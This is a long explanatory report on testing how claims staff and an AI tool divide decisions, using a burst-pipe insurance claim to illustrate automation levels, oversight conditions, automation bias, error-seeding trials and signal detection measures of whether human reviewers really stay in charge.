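# Testing how staff and AI share decisions before rollout, and whether the human stays in charge

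## Ways of dividing decisions between people and AI

An organisation that brings an AI system into its work has to settle how the system and the staff will divide decisions. Such a division is called an interaction mode, and it fixes who proposes, who decides, who acts and who can stop the action. Engineers were already classifying these modes in the 1970s, for machines that people steered from a distance. Researchers have since adapted the classifications to many other kinds of automation, most recently to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with software tools towards a goal instead of only answering questions. An organisation cannot tell from a mode's description alone how its staff will behave in it, which is the reason for trying modes out before wide use. Planning such a trial requires a way to describe the modes and a test of whether the person in each one really decides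 anything.

An insurer might use an AI tool to assess home insurance claims. A customer reports water damage from a burst pipe under her kitchen floor. Her policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks. The tool processes her account, her photographs and the plumber's invoice, then recommends refusing the claim because an old stain in one photograph looks like the mark of a slow leak. The stain is unrelated to the pipe, so the recommendation is wrong.

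The insurer could set up this tool in four ways. It could have the tool give advice only when a claims handler asks for it. It could show the handler a recommendation on every claim and leave her to write the decision. It could have the tool draft the refusal letter and send it once the handler approves. Or it could have the tool send the letter immediately, while a handler watches a running list of decisions and steps in where she sees a mistake. The tool makes the same error in all four set-ups, but the handler's chance of catching it differs.

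### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known scale for dividing decisions between people and computers goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles from a distance. It set out ten steps from fully manual to fully automated, at a time when the popular view was that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the version in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, and applies each step to the burst-pipe claim.

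| Level | What the computer does | On the burst-pipe claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone | The handler reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The tool lists full payment, part payment, refusal and an inspection |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The tool leaves refusal and an inspection |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The tool suggests refusal |
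| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The letter goes out when the handler clicks |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the handler blocks it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The letter goes out and appears in the handler's list |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks | The handler learns of the refusal if she looks it up |
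| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules select the case | The handler sees the refusals that the tool picks for her |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No handler sees the claim |

Approval of the drafted letter is level 5. The handler who watches the running list is at level 7, or at level 6 if the letter waits a while for her. The step from level 5 to level 6 is important because, if the handler does nothing, the refusal is held back at level 5 but goes out at level 6. The popular terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" mark the same division. A person is "in the loop" if the system cannot go ahead without her, and "on the loop" if it goes ahead by itself while she watches and can intervene. People use both terms loosely, so it is safer to ask what the system does when the person is away.

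Watching is also an odd kind of work. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which automation left operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Those jobs were in control rooms and cockpits, more or less, but the description also fits the handler watching her list quite well.

The ten levels do not distinguish advice on request from a recommendation on every claim. Both are level 4, since the tool suggests one option in each. The difference matters because a handler who asks for advice can read the file first, while a handler who gets a recommendation with every file usually cannot avoid seeing it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on how seeing a recommendation affects people's decisions. A judge who sees a high risk score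 for a defendant becomes more likely to rate the defendant as high-risk, because the score draws attention to information that agrees with it. Making people think about the case for a while before they decide seems to partly counter this effect, though they then like the system less.

A second gap is that the list treats the tool's work as a single act. Parasuraman and colleagues split it into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out) and give each its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. On the burst-pipe claim, gathering means collecting the policy, the photographs and the invoice, and analysis means working out the likely cause and the cost of repair. The tool can do nearly all of both in all four set-ups, which differ in the other two functions. In selecting a decision, the tool's role ranges from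 offering an opinion when the handler wants one to choosing alone. In carrying it out, the role ranges from none, with the handler writing the letter, to sending the letter unasked.

This is more informative than one number, and it reveals a weakness in the modes that look safest. If the tool's summary of a claim leaves out the plumber's invoice, which records that the pipe burst, a handler with full authority to decide will decide without that evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues intended their model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation changes a person's work rather than just reducing it. They wanted designers to look first at how a given level of automation affects the person's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skills, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

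### Roles for the user, and what workers want

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes autonomy in terms of five roles for the user, rather than in terms of the machine. It defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement.

An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. The agent may suggest an action but does not carry it out until the operator agrees. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, can edit its plan and output, and can take over any of its tasks at any time. A consultant may be unable to take over tasks. She can pause the agent, comment on its work and ask it for changes, but she cannot make them herself. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, such as a missing password, or needs her consent to a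 consequential action. She can specify beforehand which actions need consent. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The handler who gets advice, whether she asked for it or not, is an operator on this list, and the handler who approves drafted letters is an approver. The handler who watches the running list fits less well. If she can cancel a single letter, she has more control than an observer. An observer can only stop all of the agent's activity, and people will rarely halt a whole claims department to correct one refusal. The collaborator and the consultant have no counterpart among the four set-ups because those roles involve a longer job, such as an agent that contacts the plumber, books an inspector and works out a settlement.

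Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step. To find an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark, say 95 per cent of a set of closed claims, and runs the agent with no help. If it passes, it is at level five, where the user only observes. If it fails, it runs again with a user on standby who can only approve or reject. If it fails again, the user also gives feedback as a consultant would, and her involvement increases with each further failure. The user logs what she does, and her role when the agent passes determines its level. An agent at the lowest level needs five rounds, so they suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to end up.

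A weak agent that never asks for anything and a strong agent whose developers programmed it to wait for consent would both fail the round without a user, and both might pass once somebody supplies approvals and rejections. They would then get the same level, one because of its ability and the other because of its design, although Feng and colleagues wanted to keep ability and design separate. The procedure also finds the least help the agent needs to pass, so an insurer cannot infer from it that a handler in the approver's role would notice a bad refusal. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open questions for the approver's role.

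*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports workers' views on how to divide work between people and AI. Its Human Agency Scale has five steps. At H1 the agent handles the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to do its best. At H3 the agent and the human work as equal partners and do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Higher steps are not meant to be better. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers from 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts rated how much human involvement the same tasks required given the technology of the time.

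H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. H1 was the experts' most common choice in 16, including computer programmers and travel agents. Workers and experts agreed on the step for only 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for about a quarter. For 46.1 per cent of tasks, the same workers were positive about having an agent do the task for them, so their wish for more involvement did not reflect general hostility to automation.

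The survey's wording makes the H3 result harder to interpret than it seems. Shao and colleagues call these ratings the workers' "desired" level, but the workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A travel agent who answers "considerable" may want that much collaboration or may only doubt the software. The experts' ratings are also uncertain. Agreement between the experts was moderate (a coefficient of 0.511, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and they judged the systems of early 2025, so their ratings have probably aged faster than the workers'. The scale also measures involvement, which is different from authority, since a handler who spends all day typing facts into the claims tool is heavily involved but makes no decisions.

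### Whether one line is enough

Most of these scales are a single line from full human control to full automation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that this misleads designers, because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He treats automation and control as two separate dimensions, so a designer can aim for a lot of both. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the shot and can change the settings. Similarly, a claims tool could collect every document, mark the stain on the photograph, and set out two explanations of it with the evidence for each, while letting the handler alter any part.

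Defenders of levels have a few answers. The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* points out that the 1978 levels were meant to counter the all-or-nothing view of automation, not to guide designers. The four functions can also already describe the camera, which automates much of the gathering and analysis but much less of the selection. And the trade-off remains for a single action at a given moment, since the refusal letter either waits for the handler or does not, whatever the interface. Shneiderman seems right about whole tools, but the ten levels still fairly describe a single step within one.

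A more awkward criticism is that models of types and levels of automation may not describe what operators do in complex systems. In a reply to their colleague David Kaber, the human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him about this and about the need for research to move from artificial tasks to real operating environments. If they are right, putting a tool at level 5 describes an insurer's set-up but doesn't predict how its handlers will behave, so the insurer would have to watch them to find out.

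### Formal and real authority

In this report, a person is in charge of a decision if she has the right to settle it and the outcome depends on her own judgement. The second condition means that if she had judged differently, the outcome would have been different. If the tool makes an error that a competent handler could detect, a handler in charge detects it, and the customer gets a different letter. With a very good tool, she might hardly ever disagree and still be in charge.

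*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Real authority goes largely to whoever has the information. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, some of them disastrous, and each can put effort into finding out which is which. The boss finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If the boss knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows, she accepts his proposal, because a blind choice could be ruinous and their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss keeps the right to decide.

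The model was about people, but the same arithmetic applies to the claims handler and her tool. The tool has a proposal for every file, so *e* is close to 1. Suppose she has time to check one file in five properly. Then *E* is 0.2, and the tool in effect decides about 80 of every 100 claims, although she signs them all. It is rational for her to accept proposals she can't check if they are usually sound.

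The comparison does not hold in one respect that matters for oversight. In the model, the boss knows when she is uninformed, and a subordinate who has investigated knows the facts. But a claims tool can be wrong about the stain, and a handler who has glanced at its tidy summary may believe she has looked into the case.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A handler can have formal authority without real authority for several reasons. Sterz and colleagues offer a way to sort them. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and an overseer's job is to watch a system's output or actions and correct them. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power (she can change what happens), epistemic access (she knows enough to see when and how to change it), self-control (she commands her own attention and actions) and fitting intentions (she wants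 to do the job properly). Each condition comes in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough in a given setting.

In their account, the power, knowledge and self-control together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If a handler lacks one of them, she is a poor safeguard, and her employer would be wrong to blame her for a bad outcome.

Suppose the handler's job description gives her formal authority to make the final decision on every water-damage claim. The refusal of the burst-pipe claim then appears on her screen.

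The handler sees that the tool's refusal is wrong and clicks "overrule". The click only stores a note in the file. The payment system takes its instructions from the tool, so the refusal goes out that evening. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, and the plainest example is a stop button that does not work. They accept that limited control may sometimes be enough. The overseer of a tool that ranks university applicants, for example, may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A pseudo-option may also do harm beyond the single case. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash, than participants who had one. These results describe how participants felt, not how many errors they caught. Still, a handler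 who has learnt that her clicks change nothing has little reason to open the photographs.

A handler with a working button may still lack the information she needs to use it. If her screen shows only the recommended decision, a confidence score and the phrase "evidence of gradual leakage", without the photograph or the invoice, she can stop the refusal but has no grounds to do so. Sterz and colleagues require only enough knowledge to recognise the risk and know an action that would reduce it. A handler with twenty seconds per claim has much the same problem as a handler who cannot see the invoice.

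A reviewer may have the photograph, the invoice and enough time to check them, yet still miss the stain and approve the recommendation because it is the end of a long shift and the last three hundred were fine. Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean that a person can decide on any of the courses open to her and follow through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Their example is a fleet of self-driving vehicles so uneventful to oversee that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, which is more the fault of the job than of the person.

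A rested, attentive claims handler may recognise that the tool has wrongly refused a claim and still let the refusal stand, because her bonus depends on how many claims she closes and she must write a report each time she departs from the tool. Sterz and colleagues discuss both kinds of pressure. A personnel manager who must find the best candidates and also correct an unfair hiring tool has two duties that can conflict. Accountability may make a person pay closer attention, but if she has to explain only her overrides, she may leave a wrong output alone. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and the psychology of job design, suggests that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

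The inattentive handler is close to what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice, or to miss what the system fails to flag, when unaided judgement would have done better. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition in which the machine's output becomes "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The comparison with unaided judgement is essential because the tool did not cause the handler's error if she would have mistaken the stain for a slow leak without it. Frequent agreement with the system is not in itself bias either, so a trial needs better measures than a count of overrides.

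Automation bias is most likely when a system works well, because people then have good reason to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for some time, "learned carelessness" can set in, and it can affect more than one of the conditions for oversight. The handler first stops looking things up, so she knows less about the case. Later she may be unable to concentrate on the files, or may no longer see checking them as her job. An update that improves an insurer's tool could therefore make staff worse at overseeing the tool.

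### From one overseer to several layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) rework these ideas in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, drawing on discussions at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German venue for computer science meetings. Two of the twenty researchers had also worked on the 2024 paper. They keep the link to that paper's conditions but judge oversight by its results, calling it effective to the degree that it makes harm from the system less likely and less severe. A handler could have power, knowledge, self-control and good intentions, and still overrule sound recommendations as often as bad ones. She would be in charge of her decisions, but customers might be no better off. The most demanding standard they describe asks her to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that she and the tool together do better than either would separately.

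They also break down the overseer's power into several requirements. Permission to intervene is only one of these, and others include skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with other overseers. The intervention also has to be feasible, given the effort, time and money it takes. They break down knowledge in a similar way. The information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A handler can fail on the burst pipe because the photograph was missing, because she overlooked the stain, or because she took it for a leak. The first problem calls for a different screen and the last for training.

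Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that two official overseers might each leave the oversight to the other. But these were paper exercises by the template's own designers, who did not measure whether it reduced harm.

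The bigger change is that more than one person is responsible for oversight. The framework separates the task, which may already involve a human user, from oversight of the task, though one person may have a part in both. It then divides oversight into at least three layers. One person corrects single outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases and has the tool retrained or the work reorganised, and a compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. The handler who stops the burst-pipe refusal helps one customer. Unless she can report the misread stain to someone who reviews refusals in bulk and can get the tool changed, another handler will face the same mistake, perhaps when too tired to catch it.

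## How a test with staff is set up and what it measures

An insurer can watch its handlers work with a claims tool in several ways, from an afternoon with paper drawings to a release phased over months. It usually makes sense to start with cheap tests that cannot hurt a customer and use the results to plan the more expensive ones. A small insurer may never be able to afford a randomised pilot, but it should at least know which questions that leaves open.

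### From a mock-up to a staged rollout

An insurer can hold a workshop before it has a working tool. A few handlers try out drawings of the screens, or work at a real screen while a colleague in another room types the recommendations an AI would give. Researchers call the second method a "Wizard of Oz" set-up.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops with twelve people from computer science and psychology who had experience of grading. They met in four groups of three for two sessions of two hours each. The researchers gave them 41 student answers to each of two exercises, a sample solution, and the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded. The participants had twenty minutes to check the AI's grading, less than fifteen seconds per answer. They then discussed what they would have needed, and in the second session each group built a paper mock-up of the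 screen it wanted.

Most participants began by grading each answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's, instead of overseeing its work. On reflection, they found this inefficient and impossible to finish. One blamed the formatting of the answers for bringing back old grading habits. Their later ideas were more selective: checking answers with no points or full points, unusual answers, and students who had narrowly failed. Two groups left the accept and reject buttons for single answers out of their mock-ups to avoid encouraging users to regrade everything.

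An insurer that learns this from a test on paper can change the screen before anyone has programmed it, but it can't learn how many wrong refusals its handlers would stop. The researchers analysed what their participants said and drew, and twelve people new to a twenty-minute task are a poor guide to how handlers work in the last hour of a shift. Having a colleague play the AI is also a problem, because a colleague tends to make human mistakes, which handlers already know how to look for.

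In a silent trial, the tool runs on live claims and the insurer stores its recommendations without showing them to the handlers who decide, much as hospitals do with diagnostic tools. The insurer learns how often the tool is wrong on its own customers' claims and what kinds of mistake it makes, such as regularly mistaking old stains for slow leaks. To count mistakes, the insurer needs a right answer for each claim, and the handler's decision isn't reliable enough to serve as one. If the handler was wrong, a correct recommendation is counted as an error, and if both made the same mistake, it is missed. A panel of senior staff should therefore determine the right answer for a sample of claims, including some on which handler and tool agree. The trial doesn't measure how handlers react to advice, because they haven't seen any.

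In a parallel run, two teams decide the same claims, but only one sees the tool's advice. The insurer then compares their decisions and the time they took. Engine inspectors in France have also used this approach. The teams need different people, because a handler who has just decided a claim with the tool will remember it. The insurer pays to have each claim handled twice, so the run tends to be short and include few wrong recommendations. If the tool errs on one claim in a hundred, 300 claims will contain about three errors, far too few to tell whether staff catch them.

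Seeding gets round this by planting wrong recommendations among closed claims, or among live ones with a check that stops the letter, and counting how many the handlers reject. The planted errors should vary in size and are best modelled on mistakes from the silent trial. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people who monitored an algorithm's estimates of other people's performance adjusted 64 per cent of those with smaller errors and 60 per cent of those that were at least 26 percentiles off. The difference is small, but people were less likely to adjust the worst estimates, which are the ones an insurer would most want staff to catch. Joint Activity Testing, which its developers describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, extends the idea by measuring how the same kind of staff perform with strong, mediocre and poor AI output. The developers found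 that experts often struggle to recognise and recover from the AI's mistakes.

Handlers should know beforehand that some recommendations will be wrong. This is fairer to them, and hiding the errors would work only once. The warning will make them more watchful than on an ordinary working day.

A randomised pilot compares ways of working in the real job. The insurer randomly assigns handlers to, for example, advice on request or a recommendation on every claim, so that the keenest people don't all end up in one group. Randomising handlers or teams is usually better than randomising single claims, because a handler who gets advice on some claims will apply what she learns to the others. With proper randomisation and enough handlers, the insurer can attribute a difference in speed or complaints to the way of working. It still can't detect most wrong decisions, because a customer who accepts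 a wrongful refusal looks the same in the records as one with no valid claim. The pilot therefore also needs seeded errors or an audited sample.

In a staged rollout, one office after another gets the tool, preferably in random order, and the offices still waiting serve as the comparison. A rollout lasts long enough to show how the job changes over time, such as whether managers raise the number of claims per day or handlers stop opening the photographs. The comparison is weaker than in a pilot, because a wet winter or a software update can change the results midway, and eventually every office has the tool and there is none left to compare with. A rollout is also awkward to reverse, so an insurer that wants to be able to stop should write down in advance which result would make it do so, such as handlers catching less than an agreed share of seeded errors.

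### What an override rate hides

Suppose the insurer is at the seeding stage. Twenty handlers each judge 100 closed claims, and a senior panel has already decided whether each claim should be paid or refused. The tool recommends the wrong answer on 10 of each handler's 100 claims, so 200 of the 2,000 decisions come with wrong advice and 1,800 with right advice. The handlers reject 60 of the wrong recommendations and 54 of the right ones. Another 20 comparable handlers judge the same claims without the tool.

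The override rate, the share of all recommendations that the handlers reject, is 114 out of 2,000, or 5.7 per cent. Almost half of the rejected recommendations are right, and the handlers accept 70 per cent of the wrong ones. A manager who compares only the override rate with the tool's 10 per cent error rate might miss this and be reassured. With the same override rate, the handlers could have decided anywhere from 84.3 per cent of claims correctly, if they rejected only right recommendations, to 95.7 per cent, if they rejected only wrong ones.

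Override rates from real offices are just as hard to interpret. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites figures for RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it in 3.2 per cent of cases, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it classes as high-risk do reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but these two figures do not show how often they should have objected, because a high-risk rating is not necessarily wrong when the prisoner does not reoffend.

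Accuracy is somewhat more informative. The handlers with the tool were right on 90.3 per cent of claims, counting the 1,746 sound recommendations they accepted and the 60 wrong ones they rejected. The tool alone would have been right on 90.0 per cent, so the twenty handlers added only six correct decisions in 2,000. The unaided handlers got 84 per cent right, so using the tool improved accuracy by about 6 points, far more than the 0.3 points gained by having handlers review its recommendations.

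The insurer also needs the unaided group to check for automation bias. On the 200 claims where the tool's advice was wrong, the unaided handlers got 160 right (80 per cent), while the handlers with the tool got 60 right. The wrong advice therefore led to 100 fewer correct decisions, and the right advice led to 226 more on the other claims.

Gaube and colleagues describe three forms of effective oversight. In the most demanding, the person and the tool together do better than either would alone. In the other two, the person takes over when the system fails or detects its errors. The handlers in the example just about achieve the joint gain, but they detect fewer than a third of the system's errors. An insurer should therefore decide before the test which form of oversight it wants from its handlers.

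### Spotting errors and being willing to object

A handler can let a wrong recommendation pass because she can't tell it from a right one, or because she has doubts but doesn't voice them. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two causes separately. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the handler objects when her suspicion passes a threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve for right recommendations and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for wrong ones.

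Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. The position of her threshold, written c, is its distance from the midpoint between the peaks, so a positive c means that she is slow to object. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of wrong recommendations that the handlers reject (0.30), F is the share of right ones they reject (0.03), and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Since z(0.30) is −0.52 and z(0.03) is −1.88, d′ is about 1.36 and c is about 1.20.

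The handlers' d′ of 1.36 means that they can tell wrong advice from right to a fair degree; a d′ of zero would mean that they could not. With a threshold at the midpoint, they would have caught about 75 per cent of the wrong recommendations but also rejected about 25 per cent of the right ones, or some 450 claims. If the insurer wants handlers to catch more wrong recommendations, a course on recognising stains may therefore help less than dropping the report they must write for every override.

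If all mistakes count the same, the handlers would do best to object even less often, because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. The best threshold for people with this sensitivity is then about 1.62 (the natural logarithm of 9, divided by d′), which is higher than the one they use. At that threshold they would catch only about 35 of the 200 errors but be right on 90.8 per cent of claims. An insurer that rewards its staff for accuracy alone therefore gives them an incentive to let more wrong advice through.

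Published figures should be compared with some care because researchers define the measures differently. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count following right advice as a hit, so their c has the opposite sign and a negative value indicates readiness to accept advice. Their rates also cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the AI.

### Judging before seeing the advice

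Handlers might object more readily if they had already formed their own view. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes AI-first work, in which a person sees the recommendation and then accepts or rejects it, from human-first work, in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation.

Suppose another twenty handlers get the same claims and the same advice, but record "pay" or "refuse" before the recommendation appears. They reject 110 of the 200 wrong recommendations and 144 of the 1,800 right ones.

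| | Without the tool | Advice shown first | Own view first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the 200 claims with wrong advice | 160 | 60 | 110 |
| Right on the 1,800 claims with right advice | 1,520 | 1,746 | 1,656 |
| Accuracy | 84.0% | 90.3% | 88.3% |
| Override rate | – | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | – | 1.36 | 1.53 |
| Threshold (c) | – | 1.20 | 0.64 |

Sensitivity rises only a little. Mainly, the handlers object more readily, to good advice as well as bad. Because good advice is much more common than bad, these extra objections lower accuracy to 88.3 per cent, below that of the tool alone.

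Recording a view first can still be the better arrangement. It stops 50 more errors but leads to 90 more needless overrides. If a missed error costs M and a needless override costs N, mistakes cost 140M + 54N when the advice comes first and 90M + 144N when the handler's own view comes first. Recording a view first is therefore cheaper when 50M > 90N, which means a missed error costs more than 1.8 times as much as a needless override. A missed error may leave a family paying for its own kitchen floor, while a needless override may mean that the insurer pays for a slow leak the policy excludes. Many people would put the ratio above 1.8, but the insurer should choose a ratio before it sees the results, and it should also count the time handlers spend recording their views.

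Recording a handler's view before the AI's recommendation appears also helps whoever runs the test. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction, saw AI advice and then decided, and the researchers measured reliance by comparing the answers before and after the advice. An insurer that does the same can see on each claim whether a handler gave up a right answer for a wrong one. But these first answers are only as good as the effort handlers put into them. A handler who is behind on her quota and knows the recommendation is about to appear can click "pay" every time.

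Experiments suggest that people follow wrong advice less often when they have to think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to find and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately with an explanation, while others had to choose for themselves first, wait thirty seconds, or click to see it. When the suggestion was wrong, those shown it immediately chose the AI's ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the three slower designs combined.

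These three designs did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than the other two. They also did not improve accuracy across all the questions. On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with no AI did best, finding the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent with the slower designs and 8 per cent with the immediate suggestion. Participants who trusted or liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, which is a reason not to judge a pilot by a satisfaction survey.

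Agudo and colleagues tested the order directly. In the first of their two experiments, 150 people in Spain judged from witness statements whether three defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI gave the right assessment of the first two defendants and the wrong one of the third. The two experiments showed that wrong AI support made judgements less accurate, particularly when people received it before judging for themselves. The participants were laypeople, not officials, and those in the first experiment saw only one wrong assessment each, so the size of the effect may be different in an office. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on pretrial release, in which people who judged both before and after seeing an algorithm's estimate were more accurate than people who saw it first or not at all. So the fall in accuracy in the claims example is possible but not inevitable.

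People who make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer may then stick to it. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. People adopted the AI's answer in only 34 per cent of cases where it was right and they had first been wrong. They kept their own answer in 80 per cent of cases where they had first been right and the AI was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly reports that pathologists resisted suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Automation bias "in its purest form" occurred in about 7 per cent of cases, and the pathologists still did better with the AI than without it.

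Berger and colleagues propose having the person and the AI judge each case separately. If a claims handler and the tool agreed, their answer would stand. If they disagreed, a second handler, who also hadn't seen the AI's advice, would break the tie. By recombining the decisions in the ten datasets, the researchers estimated that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. But it did about 12 points worse on cases where the AI was wrong, because people tended to make mistakes on the same cases, and the tie-breaker often gave the same wrong answer as the AI. It also needs a second person in roughly a fifth to a half of cases.

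How well this would work in the claims office depends on whether handlers make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are unrelated, the procedure would get about 94 per cent of the 2,000 claims right and stop 128 of the 200 errors. But in the ten datasets, tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right and rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. At those rates, the claims office would get about 90 per cent of claims right and stop 75 errors. The insurer should therefore test the procedure on its own staff before it pays for the extra handlers.

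### What a small or short test can miss

The percentages in the claims example are less precise than they look because each handler saw only ten wrong recommendations. If a handler caught three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the insurer can't use the test to rank or discipline individual handlers.

Pooling 200 answers from twenty handlers gives a less precise estimate than collecting one answer from each of 200 people, because some people catch most errors and others catch almost none. With 200 people, the interval around the 30 per cent catch rate would be about 24 to 36 per cent. With ten answers from each handler and a moderate correlation of 0.2 among each person's answers, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the interval widens to about 19 to 41 per cent.

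The rise in catches from 30 to 55 per cent is large enough to remain after this correction. The fall in accuracy from 90.3 to 88.3 per cent may be due to chance. Even if all the decisions were independent, the interval for the difference would run from 0.1 to 3.9 points, and a little clustering by handler would make it include zero. If every handler saw the same ten planted mistakes, the insurer has learnt how often handlers catch those ten, but not whether the tool's other mistakes are as easy to spot.

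Seeding errors also makes them more common than they are in real work. Suppose the tool is really wrong on one claim in a hundred, and handlers who see the advice first still reject 30 per cent of wrong recommendations and 3 per cent of right ones. In 10,000 claims, they would stop 30 errors and reject 297 sound recommendations. About nine in ten overrides would be mistakes, and the handlers would be right on 96.3 per cent of claims, against 99 per cent for the tool alone. A lower error rate also weakens the case for having handlers record their own view before they see the advice. When the tool is wrong on one claim in ten, this is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a needless override. When it is wrong on one in a hundred, the threshold is 19.8 times.

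The rates are unlikely to stay the same anyway, because people learn to be careless when errors are rare. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it also costs more to keep people vigilant as the AI's errors become rarer. To measure a realistic catch rate, an insurer would have to spread planted errors thinly over a long period, which makes it harder to get enough errors to count.

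Short pilots can also mislead because reliance can grow with use. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help that gave only instructions, only answers, or both. In an article for policymakers about his research, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports that people came to rely more on the system over time, especially where it gave direct answers. This made them less able to notice even obvious errors when the system later gave wrong guidance. He wants public agencies to test whether staff can detect failures after repeated exposure.

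The article gives no figures, so an insurer can't tell how quickly claims staff would become less vigilant. The insurer can measure this by planting new errors in the first week, the third month and the sixth month, and comparing the share that staff catch each time. A two-week pilot is too short to show the decline because staff are still curious about the tool.

### When the pair beats the better of the two

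The comparison with the tool alone is the one researchers most often leave out, and it can show that staff who do better with the tool than without it still do worse than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent interval −0.39 to −0.07).

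The average combines two opposite results. When people alone were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI alone was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review found both results using the same design for different tasks. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI alone 73 and the pair 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI alone 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though they did not test this.

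Results also varied with the kind of task. Pairs showed a loss on decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results the gain could be chance. The claims office has the less promising combination, a decision task on which the tool alone does better than handlers alone. Handlers who reach 90.3 per cent with the tool are doing better than most pairs in that position.

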